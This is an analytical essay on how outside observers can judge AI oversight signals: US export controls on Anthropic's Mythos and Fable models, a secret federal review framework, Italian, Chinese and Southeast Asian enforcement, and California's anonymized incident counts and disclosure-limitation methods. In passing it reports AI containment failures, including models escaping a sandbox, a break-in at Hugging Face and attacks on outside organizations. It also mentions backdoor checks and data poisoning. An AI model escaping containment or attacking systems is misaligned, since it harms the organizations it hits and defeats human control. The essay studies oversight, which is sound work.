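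Commerce had therefore restored access to the more powerful model first, for selected customers, and left the public version switched off. That sequence makes sense if officials doubted the safeguards meant to keep the public from misusing Mythos's abilities, and both sides say the dispute was about those safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that allies had lost a tool for their own cyber operations, so the sequence could also reflect urgency. It is moderate evidence of what concerned the government and weak evidence of how serious that concern was.

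On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day. His notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion is when a product reaches a forbidden user or use. The word "now" may mean that something had changed, and Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the company had added safeguards.

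A bargain could also explain the reversal. Lutnick's earlier letter recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but, as Axios notes, gave no details. Commerce may have lifted the controls because Anthropic repaired the model, because it made promises about future ones, or both. An observer with access to Fable 5 could look for evidence of a repair by comparing its behaviour in July with its behaviour in its first three days, but that comparison wouldn't reveal promises about later releases.

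The speed of the reversal is less helpful for judging how serious the flaw was, because officials had reason to hurry either way. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick end, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

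### The secret federal framework

Lutnick's first letter came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the voluntary framework on pre-release access. Under the order, the government and trusted partners would get each "covered" model before the general public. Officials finished the framework at the end of July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that even US allies outside the process would have to guess.

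A foreign observer doesn't know enough to judge whether a delay is unusual. The covered models and the thresholds are unpublished, according to Fortune (2026), and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If an American company stops offering a ministry early access, the ministry can't tell whether the company has found a problem or is following a rule.

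The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that restricted releases may become ordinary. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limit, and Axios reported official approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

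OpenAI's preview weakened the theory that the government was targeting only Anthropic. It also made later restrictions less informative. If most covered models go to partners first, a limited launch can follow a reassuring review as easily as an alarming one. It is more informative when a model stays in preview long after its competitors have left it.

More information came out through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy had requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the identities of participants under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework "very partly". The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information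 on AI Testing Framework*.

The government withheld the records but provided an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 28 messages to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September that identified trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

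The government confirmed the existence of a kind of confidential filing that no published rule requires, but refused to release any of it. The index is strong evidence of the lists' existence and subject matter. An analyst could also match the dates to public launches, although the 28 messages may not correspond to 28 models. The index does not show whether any model alarmed the reviewers.

In September, Protect Democracy argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, because the government had reportedly acknowledged it and disclosed it to private companies. The group also noted that Trump's order provided for classifying only the method of benchmarking models. In October, the government withheld the framework under the exemption for classified national security information. Foreign observers learned from these legal grounds that officials now treated at least part of the framework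 as a national secret, though not which part or why.

### Italy's explanations

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published its reasons when it restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In the order, the Garante mentioned media coverage of the service and its own check. It listed missing privacy information, no legal basis for collecting personal data to train models, inaccurate statements about people and no age checks. In its press release, it added that a leak on 20 March had exposed some users' data.

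Outsiders could verify most of these points without seeing anything confidential. The Garante had, in effect, identified the outside event that prompted its order. In April it published the conditions for lifting the restriction, including a privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. When ChatGPT returned on 28 April, anyone could compare OpenAI's changes with those conditions. Outsiders could not make the same comparison when Fable 5 returned, because the commitments behind its return were not explained.

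The DeepSeek case did involve a confidential document. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, for what purpose and whether they stored it in China. Two days later it restricted their processing of Italian users' data. In a public statement, it called their reply completely insufficient and said they had claimed not to operate in Italy and not to be subject to European law.

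The Garante disclosed that the companies behind DeepSeek had replied, what their main argument was and that officials had rejected it. This was far more than the AI Office had revealed about any answer to its requests by December 2026. Observers still learned almost nothing about how DeepSeek handled data, because the companies had disputed the Garante's right to ask. South Korea's privacy regulator, by contrast, reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent.

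The practical effects of the two Italian orders are a poor measure of danger. The Garante restricted data processing, and OpenAI chose to comply by blocking the whole country. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order. Lutnick's letter barred foreign nationals, and Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. If it could have, the letter would have looked much less like an emergency.

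### Grok and public behaviour

Regulators can issue many orders without relying on a company's filings. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Officials could see the images circulating on the social network X. Indonesia's block was strong evidence that its government found Grok's public behaviour unacceptable, but it provided almost no information about any safety document xAI had given to any regulator.

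Malaysia's communications regulator explained slightly more. It said that X's response to official notices relied mainly on users to report harmful content, which it considered inadequate. As with DeepSeek, officials were describing a company's reply that the public had not seen. Indonesia said that X had sent a letter setting out planned improvements, but only when it lifted its block on 1 February.

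| Order | Reasons published at the time | Confidential document involved | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy on ChatGPT, March 2023 | Detailed legal grounds | Apparently none | Conditions for return; a finding that OpenAI had not notified the authority of the leak |
| Italy on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Legal grounds and a description of the reply | The companies' reply | South Korea's findings on data transfers |
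| Indonesia and Malaysia on Grok, January 2026 | Harmful images; in Malaysia, also weak replies from X | None apparent in Indonesia; X's replies in Malaysia | X's letter to Indonesia promising improvements |
| United States on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Pre-release test material existed, but the reported trigger was an outside demonstration | Leaked letters, mostly in general or legal terms |

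Published reasons are more informative than the severity of a measure, partly because someone can contradict them. If the Garante had misdescribed DeepSeek's reply, the companies could have released the reply or gone to court. A shutdown contains no claim to disprove, and governments with quite different motives can order the same measure.

However, the reasons regulators give for their orders are also biased. A regulator that expects a lawsuit will choose grounds it can prove easily, and a missing privacy notice is easier to prove than a dangerous capability. It may also omit a serious matter because the evidence is confidential. An observer can give considerable weight to what a regulator states about a filing in an order, but should not assume that the filing omits a topic just because the order does.

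### What a fine encodes

Regulators combine several considerations when they set a fine, so although the result is a number, it may not be more exact evidence than a suspension. Under the EU's data protection law, they must weigh the gravity and duration of an infringement, the company's intent, its past record and its cooperation, among other things, and a large company's maximum fine rises with its turnover. When the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, it must consider gravity, duration and commitments made in a code of practice.

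An observer usually can't tell how serious an infringement was from the size of the fine alone. Suppose a regulator fines companies 0.5 percent of turnover for a moderate infringement and 1 percent for a serious one, and halves the fine for those that cooperate. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion is fined €50 million, it may have committed a moderate infringement and not cooperated, or committed a serious one and cooperated. If half of all companies cooperate in either case, the fine is equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the decision also said that the company had earned a reduction, the observer would know that the infringement was serious.

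The Garante's fine on OpenAI involved several of these factors. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million penalty over ChatGPT and said it had taken the company's cooperative attitude into account. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The fine was small relative to the company's worldwide revenue, so it could look harsh or lenient depending on the comparison.

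Outsiders learned more from the stated grounds. The Garante said that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data leak. European law normally requires a company to report such a leak to the authority within 72 hours, in a confidential notification. OpenAI had described the leak publicly at the time, but only the Garante's statement showed that the expected notification was missing.

News of the missing notification came 21 months after the leak. Before imposing a fine, a regulator has to investigate, hear the company's defence and write a decision that can survive an appeal, while a suspension can be provisional. By December 2024 OpenAI had released several newer models, and learning about the missing notification was of little use to a government deciding whether to trust them.

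A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the original order. A court can annul a fine over jurisdiction, procedure, the law or the facts. If this court did so because the Garante had acted too late, for example, OpenAI would still have failed to notify the Garante. A ministry that had treated the fine as proof of bad safeguards would need to know the court's reasons before deciding how much of its conclusion to withdraw.

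Future fines under the AI Act could be more direct evidence. The Commission can fine a model provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A foreign ministry would learn more about a confidential filing from a small fine on that ground, with a sentence explaining what the company had left out, than from a fine of hundreds of millions of euros for lacking a copyright policy.

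## What China's registry and enforcement notices reveal

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model against a national standard with published pass marks and submit the results. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, keeps the results confidential but publishes the names of the services it accepts. Foreign observers therefore know roughly what the company behind a listed service must have claimed, which they can't work out for filings in California or the EU.

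The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly accepted generative AI services, reports 133 additions in September and October, bringing the total to 1,245 by 31 October 2026.

### How a service gets onto the list

The duty applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", an official phrase for services that could sway or organize large numbers of people. Chinese regulators used this test before chatbots became common. Rules from March 2022 required providers of recommendation algorithms with these attributes to file details of the algorithms and carry out security assessments, as the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

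A provider applies through its local cyberspace office. Zhu and Lü (2026), lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, write in *企业AI备案了吗？* (roughly "Has your company filed its AI?") that the file usually has to describe the model's origin, its training data, what the service can do, and how the provider controls content and manages risk. The confidential filing includes a security self-assessment, in which the provider reports its own test results. Once the CAC lists the service, the provider must display the model's name and filing number in the product.

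Apps that simply call a listed model go through a lighter procedure, registration with the local office. The CAC had counted 955 registered apps by the end of October.

The exemptions matter more to a foreign ministry, because a developer's strongest unreleased model may not appear in any file. Tools that a company offers only to its own staff generally need neither procedure, according to Zhu and Lü, and the rules do not cover research and development that involves no service to the public in mainland China. China's list therefore has no equivalent of California's internal-use summaries.

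### What a listing implies about the file

The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters wrote it partly to support the listing procedure. It names 31 risks that training data and answers should avoid, and it sets these marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
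|---|---|---|
| Model's answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusal of legitimate questions | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Training data free of prohibited content, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% |
| Training data free of prohibited content, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% |

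The limit on refusing legitimate questions stops a provider from passing with a model that avoids every question about Chinese history or politics.

If the CAC holds applicants to these marks, the applicant for a listed service must have claimed no more than 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and no more than 15 answers to 300 questions that the model should have refused. Suppose 20 percent of applicants fall below one of the marks, and the CAC lists 5 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Then the chance that a listed service's file contains a failing result is about 1.5 percent. A listing is therefore unusually good evidence of what a regulator considered adequate, and more than a thousand services are listed.

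The inference depends on how strictly the CAC applies the standard. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given fierce competition and the rapid release of models in China. If the CAC listed 40 percent of the applicants that had failing results, the chance that a listed service's file contains a failing result would rise from 1.5 to 11 percent.

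The current marks are also a more reliable guide to recent listings than to old ones. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 listed services at the end of 2025, so 497 of the 1,245 on October's list joined in 2026. Most of the others joined before the standard took effect, when providers worked from an earlier technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

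### What the pass marks leave out

A model that gives 99 bad answers in 1,000 and one that gives a single bad answer both pass and are listed the same way. The fact that the CAC listed two Chinese developers therefore doesn't help an observer compare them.

The provider also has a lot of control over its score, because it writes the test questions in a self-assessment. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 4 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones. It scores about 91 percent and passes if 80 percent of the questions are easy, but scores 83 percent and fails if only half are.

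The standard limits this freedom by requiring at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of 17 risks related to "socialist core values" and discrimination and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to only 1,130 questions, so the provider can use the remaining 870 on topics that its model handles well. A model could fail every question in five of the 14 smaller categories, including the one on endangering people's physical or mental health, and still score 95 percent overall. The separate refusal test does not have to cover those categories.

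For a ministry worried about loss of control, the bigger problem is that none of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to break into computers, help design a weapon or deceive its developer. The risks include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or obscenity, spreading harmful falsehoods, discrimination, infringing copyright and invading privacy. A question about making explosives might fall under the category for other illegal content, but the test would record only whether the model gave a prohibited answer, not how dangerous its knowledge was. A model with dangerous capabilities is therefore about as likely to be listed as one without them, which means a listing has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

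The standard does require some security measures. Providers must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their code and separate training systems from those that serve users. For the backdoor checks and code audits, assessors look for suitable plans and records, and the standard sets no numerical threshold. An observer can infer that the file describes these checks and audits, but not that they were done well.

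A listing is also weak evidence of which model a service runs today. The CAC's November notice records a change to one service's filing details in two months, although developers update their models often. Under the standard, providers are supposed to repeat their safety assessments in-house after important updates. Zhu and Lü point out that no public rule specifies how much further training a listed model can undergo before the result needs its own listing. A service that passed in 2024 may well now run a very different model under the same number.

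### When a name is missing or late

If a ministry cannot find a Chinese model on the list, the most likely explanations have little to do with safety. The developer may not offer the model to the public in China, or the product may use another company's listed model and appear only as a registered app. The CAC may also not have published the listing yet. It published September's and October's additions on 20 November, so a service accepted in early September could have waited 11 weeks to appear.

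Apple's experience shows that a longer delay is hard to interpret. In June 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that AI products from Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter cited geopolitical tension between China and the United States. The CAC listed Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026, more than a year after that report.

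Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) suggests another explanation. The CAC listed seven phone services that day, including those of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi. It had never before cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones. Seven companies are unlikely to have corrected deficient files at the same time. The CAC more probably decided it was ready to approve this kind of product, and the Chinese manufacturers had to wait for that decision too.

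Either explanation could be true even if nothing was wrong with Apple's file. If a delay this long had a 50 percent chance of occurring with a weak file and a 40 percent chance with a good one, it would raise the estimated probability that the file was weak from 20 percent to only 24 percent.

### The campaign notices

The CAC also runs an annual enforcement campaign called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), whose AI editions in 2025 and 2026 both started in April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content among the targets of the 2026 campaign, which also covers large models' compliance with the listing rules. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) notes that the campaign began in the same week as White House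 accusations of large-scale Chinese theft of AI technology. An annual campaign would have started around then anyway, so its timing is no evidence of an alarming filing.

The first national counts appeared in CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) describes a separate action against unlabelled AI content between the two campaigns. The figures for the 2026 campaign come from the CAC's account of the first phase, republished by Xinhuanet (2026), and from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

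| Notice | Products, sites or apps dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, campaign's first phase | Over 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| February 2026, unlabelled content | None reported | 543,000 | 13,421 |
| July 2026, campaign's first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| September 2026, campaign's second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

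The count of 14,000 products in the July 2026 notice is mainly evidence about products for which no confidential filing existed. The notice looks the most relevant to such filings because one of that phase's stated targets was failure to complete the listing or registration procedure, but most of the products cannot have had files of their own. Even at the end of October, the CAC's two totals came to 2,200 services and apps, so more than five in six of the products must have been on neither list. Many were probably small apps or agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) running on someone else's platform.

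The fourfold rise in products since 2025 does not show that AI services became more dangerous, because the 2026 campaign covered more kinds of violation and many more AI products existed by then. The counts may also depend heavily on how active a few local offices are. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (June 2025) reported that Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 agents. If the national total counted agents the same way, Shanghai accounted for about three quarters of it.

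The reports are not always consistent. Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026) presents the September figure of 5.61 million items as the total since the campaign began. The CAC had already claimed more than 6 million for the first phase, so the later figure must cover only the second phase or have been counted differently.

One action in the July notice, the removal of nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, concerns model development more directly. The phase also targeted data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data. The CAC did not name the datasets or explain how it found them. It could have learned of them from a filing, since self-assessments describe training data, but it could also have learned of them from a public tip or an inspector's own search.

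### Named companies

The July notice says that regulators in Guangdong summoned companies for talks, but it does not identify them. It names several leading developers, but as examples of good practice. DeepSeek had added checks for manipulated training data, and MiniMax was blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The remark about MiniMax implies that users had made such attempts, as users of every large chatbot probably have.

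In September the CAC named the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot. Yangcheng Pai's headline said the regulator had pressed them to "rectify", and the article specified self-checks on content harmful to minors. Xinhua's English report on the same announcement said only that the services had tightened their reviews and complied more fully with labelling rules. An observer could see a reprimand or routine progress, depending on which report they read. The four chatbots belong to some of China's largest internet companies, so the CAC had good reason to name them whatever their filings contained.

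Accusations that name a product or company have mostly concerned matters the self-assessment doesn't test. In May 2025 a government cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps that had collected personal data unlawfully, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan. Its inspectors found the violations in apps on a public app store, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), so they did not need a confidential filing.

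The most serious reported case involves the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the CAC was investigating whether data from the two companies had reached Anthropic. Anthropic had already publicly named both, an obvious outside trigger for the investigation. Alibaba was not the focus, even though the activity attributed to it was larger. Foreign observers learned of the investigation from the American press, not from a CAC notice, so other investigations may well have stayed secret.

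### Incident reports

Chinese incident-reporting rules took effect in late 2025, but a year later they had produced little that an outsider could use to judge AI developers. Neither the CAC's July account of the campaign nor its November notice gives the number of incidents companies reported or describes any of them. The only reports the July account mentions are tips from the public, for which the CAC had opened a special channel.

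The CAC would probably have published the same notices whether or not a developer had reported a grave incident, so the absence of any mention of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The self-assessment adds little evidence, although the standard requires providers to have emergency measures and keep records of how they handled security problems. An observer can assume that a listed company has told the CAC how it would respond to an incident, but not that it has said whether it has had one.

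### Files or political priorities

Specialists who read the Chinese documents differ on what drives enforcement. Some treat the files as a working tool of supervision. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review from the law firm Merits & Tree, argues that the listing procedure lets regulators understand phone-based services and deal with potential risks promptly. Zhu and Lü write that the filing duty is now enforced in practice and no longer exists only on paper, but the issue in their example was whether a file existed. Inspectors told a company that its app needed to go through one of the procedures even though it used a listed model.

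*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts more weight on politics. It describes policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on how China views its technological and economic position. On this view, the CAC could accept a file in a year when growth is the priority and reject the same file in a stricter year, even if the published marks stayed the same. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on official documents and 2024 interviews with lawyers who had handled applications, found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing". That would leave officials plenty of room for such shifts.

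The pace of listings offers a partial test. The CAC listed about 30 services a month from January to April 2026 and about 63 a month from May to October. Registered apps rose faster, from about 24 a month to about 71. Enforcement of the duty to file seems a better explanation for the increase than looser reviews in a pro-growth period. The increase followed a campaign against unlisted products, during which Huawei began checking for listings in its app store. That would have pushed many companies to apply, especially those with simple apps. Political priorities presumably helped make the duty to file one of the campaign's targets, however.

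The contents of a file should matter most when the CAC decides whether to accept it. The November notice gives the number of services that completed the procedure, but not how many applied or how many the CAC rejected.

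## What anonymized annual counts give away

California plans to report figures on critical safety incidents without names, whereas China's internet regulator names the services it accepts but keeps their test results secret. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The Office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws forbid it to disclose.

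No report had appeared by early December 2026. In August the State of California registry showed nothing filed, and Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, had no entry for AI incidents. The statute doesn't prescribe any tables, so the first report could give a single total or break it down by what the incident form records, such as the date, the reason an incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model.

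Anonymity hides less when few companies file. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters wrote that the report's anonymity would keep the public from knowing which models posed a threat, which would be a reasonable expectation if hundreds of companies were filing.

### Subtracting what is already known

Removing names protects people best when there are many cases. In 2010 the US government issued 24,287 national security letters concerning Americans, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. These letters demand customer records and usually forbid the recipient to mention them. If one phone company had revealed that it received ten, outsiders still would not have known who received the other 24,277.

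Very few companies build frontier models. The California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as developers of the leading systems. Meta also belongs on the list, and a few others may have passed the law's computing threshold.

In an invented example, five developers, A to E, could have filed, and the state's report lists four incidents, three of them from internal use. On those figures alone, there are 175 ways to divide the incidents among the developers. Ordinary public information quickly reduces that number.

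| What the observer learns | Source | Divisions that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| There were four incidents, three from internal use | State's report | 175 |
| A and B each filed one report, about internal use | Company statements | 9 |
| E offered no frontier model to outsiders that year | Product announcements | 6 |
| C reported an incident with a released model to the AI Office | European confirmation | 3 |
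| The unexplained internal-use incident happened before D began training a frontier model | Next year's report, which restates old incidents by quarter | 2 |

The observer now knows that C filed at least one report and that either C or E filed the other. Statisticians call this method differencing. It worked even though the state kept its promise of anonymity and nobody leaked a filing. A developer could infer even more than a foreign ministry, because it also knows what it filed.

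The European step is the least certain because the EU defines a serious incident differently. The incident C reported in Brussels may not be the one California counted.

Subtracting known incidents from an annual count can also give a badly wrong answer, because even famous incidents may not be in the count. The two most famous cases of 2026 were OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacks on outside organizations. The Office told legislators in August that OpenAI's incident fell below the reporting threshold, and the law doesn't seem to have covered Anthropic's either. If the Office kept to that reading and California's first report counts two incidents, an analyst who subtracted these two cases would wrongly conclude that nothing else happened. Both counted incidents would be ones the analyst had not identified, and both would have met a definition that mostly requires death,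 injury or enormous damage.

The analyst would also need to know what the Office treats as one incident. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the company had gone through 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases, according to the CalMatters transcript. A regulator could count those as one incident or three. The analyst could also misdate incidents, because the report covers those reviewed since the previous report, whenever they happened.

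Suspicion over an unexplained incident will tend to fall on the companies that publish least. CalMatters noted that only three of 13 companies in a study by a Stanford group regularly reported incidents. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. By 10 August, state officials were listing Meta as well. But a company that publishes little may have had few incidents, and subtracting the disclosed incidents from the annual count can't distinguish it from a company that is hiding them.

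### Rebuilding census records from published tables

The US Census Bureau used to assume that combining people's records into tables was enough to hide individuals. For the 2010 census, it strictly limited the release of individual records but published tables for areas as small as a single block, and some blocks had only one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

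The method is easiest to follow on a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Anyone can combine the three by hand into a full description that no single table contains.

For larger blocks, a computer searches for a set of individual records that add up to every published figure. It then checks how much any other matching set could differ from the first. For a block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one set of records of sex, age group, race and ethnicity matches the figures. Someone who knew a resident's name, address, sex and age could determine that person's race with certainty.

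In 70 percent of the country's inhabited blocks, which were home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the Bureau's tables. An attacker could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. The rebuilt records matched the file the Bureau had used to make the tables. The Bureau had already swapped some households between places in that file as a precaution, so a rebuilt record did not always show a person's true answers.

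With 32 sets of published tables, the team could rebuild the records of 82.9 million people exactly. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised that total by 14.3 million.

Some statisticians and demographers dispute that such attacks are a real threat, and several argue that the method does no better than guessing. On a block where nearly everyone is white, a guess of "white" will usually be right. But Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for every one of them, while the attack was right 95 percent of the time. That seems a good reply to the guessing objection, although the result covers only blocks the team had rebuilt perfectly.

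California's report will contain far fewer figures than a census, so readers can analyze them without a computer. They can compare its counts with company statements and European confirmations, much as they would compare several tables describing one very small census block. New York and Illinois could supply more data. AEI lists incident reporting among the main features of all three states' laws, and if the other two states also publish counts, the same incident may appear in several reports under different definitions. An incident that New York counted and California didn't probably fell short of California's threshold, so its absence from California's report would be a clue to its severity.

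### When the count is zero

California's agencies must tell the state's technology department each year which high-risk automated systems they use to make decisions about people. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they declared none in 2025 and six in 2026, including systems they had failed to report the year before. The 2025 count was therefore misleading, and anyone comparing the two totals would have overestimated how fast the state government was adopting such systems.

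SB 53's first count could be zero even if 2026 was a dangerous year. The law's reporting duty is narrow, partly because legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators therefore had reason to expect a count of zero.

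A count of zero provides almost no reassurance if the legal definition is narrow. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that at least one developer seriously lost control of a model during the year. If such an event has only a 10 percent chance of meeting the definition, and a qualifying event has a 72 percent chance of reaching the count, a zero lowers the estimate from 60 to 58 percent. If the definition covered 90 percent of such events, a zero would lower the estimate to 35 percent.

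The 72 percent figure accounts for developers that do not report and reports that the Office has not yet reviewed. The statute sets no deadline for those reviews, so an incident reported in mid-December could easily be left out of the January total. An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General summarize all critical incident and whistleblower reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

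The mandatory omissions could also make the report misleading, because details of the most serious incidents are the most likely to endanger public safety or national security. The Office would probably still count these incidents in the total, since a number alone seldom endangers anyone, but the breakdown by type is more likely to be incomplete.

Comparisons between years will be unreliable too. If the legislature widens the definition, as the Governor of California proposed in November, the count could rise from zero to ten in a year even if AI became no more dangerous. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the count will depend at least as much on the reporting rules as on what developers' models do.

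### Suppression, ranges and pooling

Statistical agencies have several standard ways to publish small counts without exposing the cases behind them. In the invented report, the true total was four incidents, three of them from internal use.

The simplest method is to suppress small cells, which means leaving out any figure below a minimum such as five. If the Office suppressed only the figure for the single incident, readers could recover it by subtracting three from four, so the Office would have to suppress a second figure. Here all three figures are below five, so applying the rule strictly would leave nothing to publish.

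To hide whether anyone has filed, the Office would have to leave a blank for zero as well as for counts from one to four. If it printed zeros, a blank would confirm that somebody had filed.

Reporting in ranges does this more neatly, since "0–4" could mean four incidents or none. American law uses ranges for national security orders, including the letters that EPIC counted. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1874* (Counsel Stack), a company that receives such orders can publish the number in bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999. GovInfo's text of the code (2015) also includes a format with bands of 500, starting with 0–499.

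The phone company Verizon reports in bands of 500. For some half-years between 2017 and 2021, its band for national security letters starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of 0. The most likely explanation is that the government had lifted the secrecy on a few letters. A band of 4–499 reveals that Verizon received at least four letters, but not the exact number.

California's legislators would learn nothing from a band of 500, since the number of AI incidents would fall in 0–499 every year. They would learn more from a band of five, but outsiders could more easily infer the exact count. If companies had already announced four qualifying incidents and the report gave 0–4, an observer would know that the state had counted no others. A single extra incident could also move the reported band from 0–4 to 5–9, which would look like a doubling to a casual reader.

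The third method is to pool several years into one figure, so that a reader can't tell which year an incident happened or match it to that year's news. The periods must not overlap. Suppose the Office reported seven incidents for 2027 to 2029 and nine for 2028 to 2030. The second total drops 2027 and adds 2030, so 2030 must have had two more incidents than 2027. An observer who knew that 2027 had none could work out that 2030 had two.

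Pooling counts across years also delays the information. A three-year total would reach a foreign ministry after developers had replaced most of the models it described. SB 53 requires an annual report, so California could pool the detailed breakdowns more easily than the total.

### Adding random noise

The fourth method is to add a random number to the true count before publishing it. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a precise limit on what such a figure can reveal. Take two versions of the Office's files that are identical except that one contains an extra incident. A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter *ε* if, for every figure the Office might publish:

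*probability with the incident ≤ e^ε × probability without it*

The same limit must hold with the two versions exchanged. *ε* therefore sets the cap on the likelihood ratio of anything the Office publishes. With *ε* set at 1, the ratio can't exceed *e*, about 2.7. If an observer thought there was a 10 percent chance that a particular incident was in the files, the published count could not raise that estimate above about 23 percent, assuming the other incidents gave no information about this one.

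The standard way to meet this limit for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The Office would draw a random number *x* from a distribution with this density:

*p(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε*

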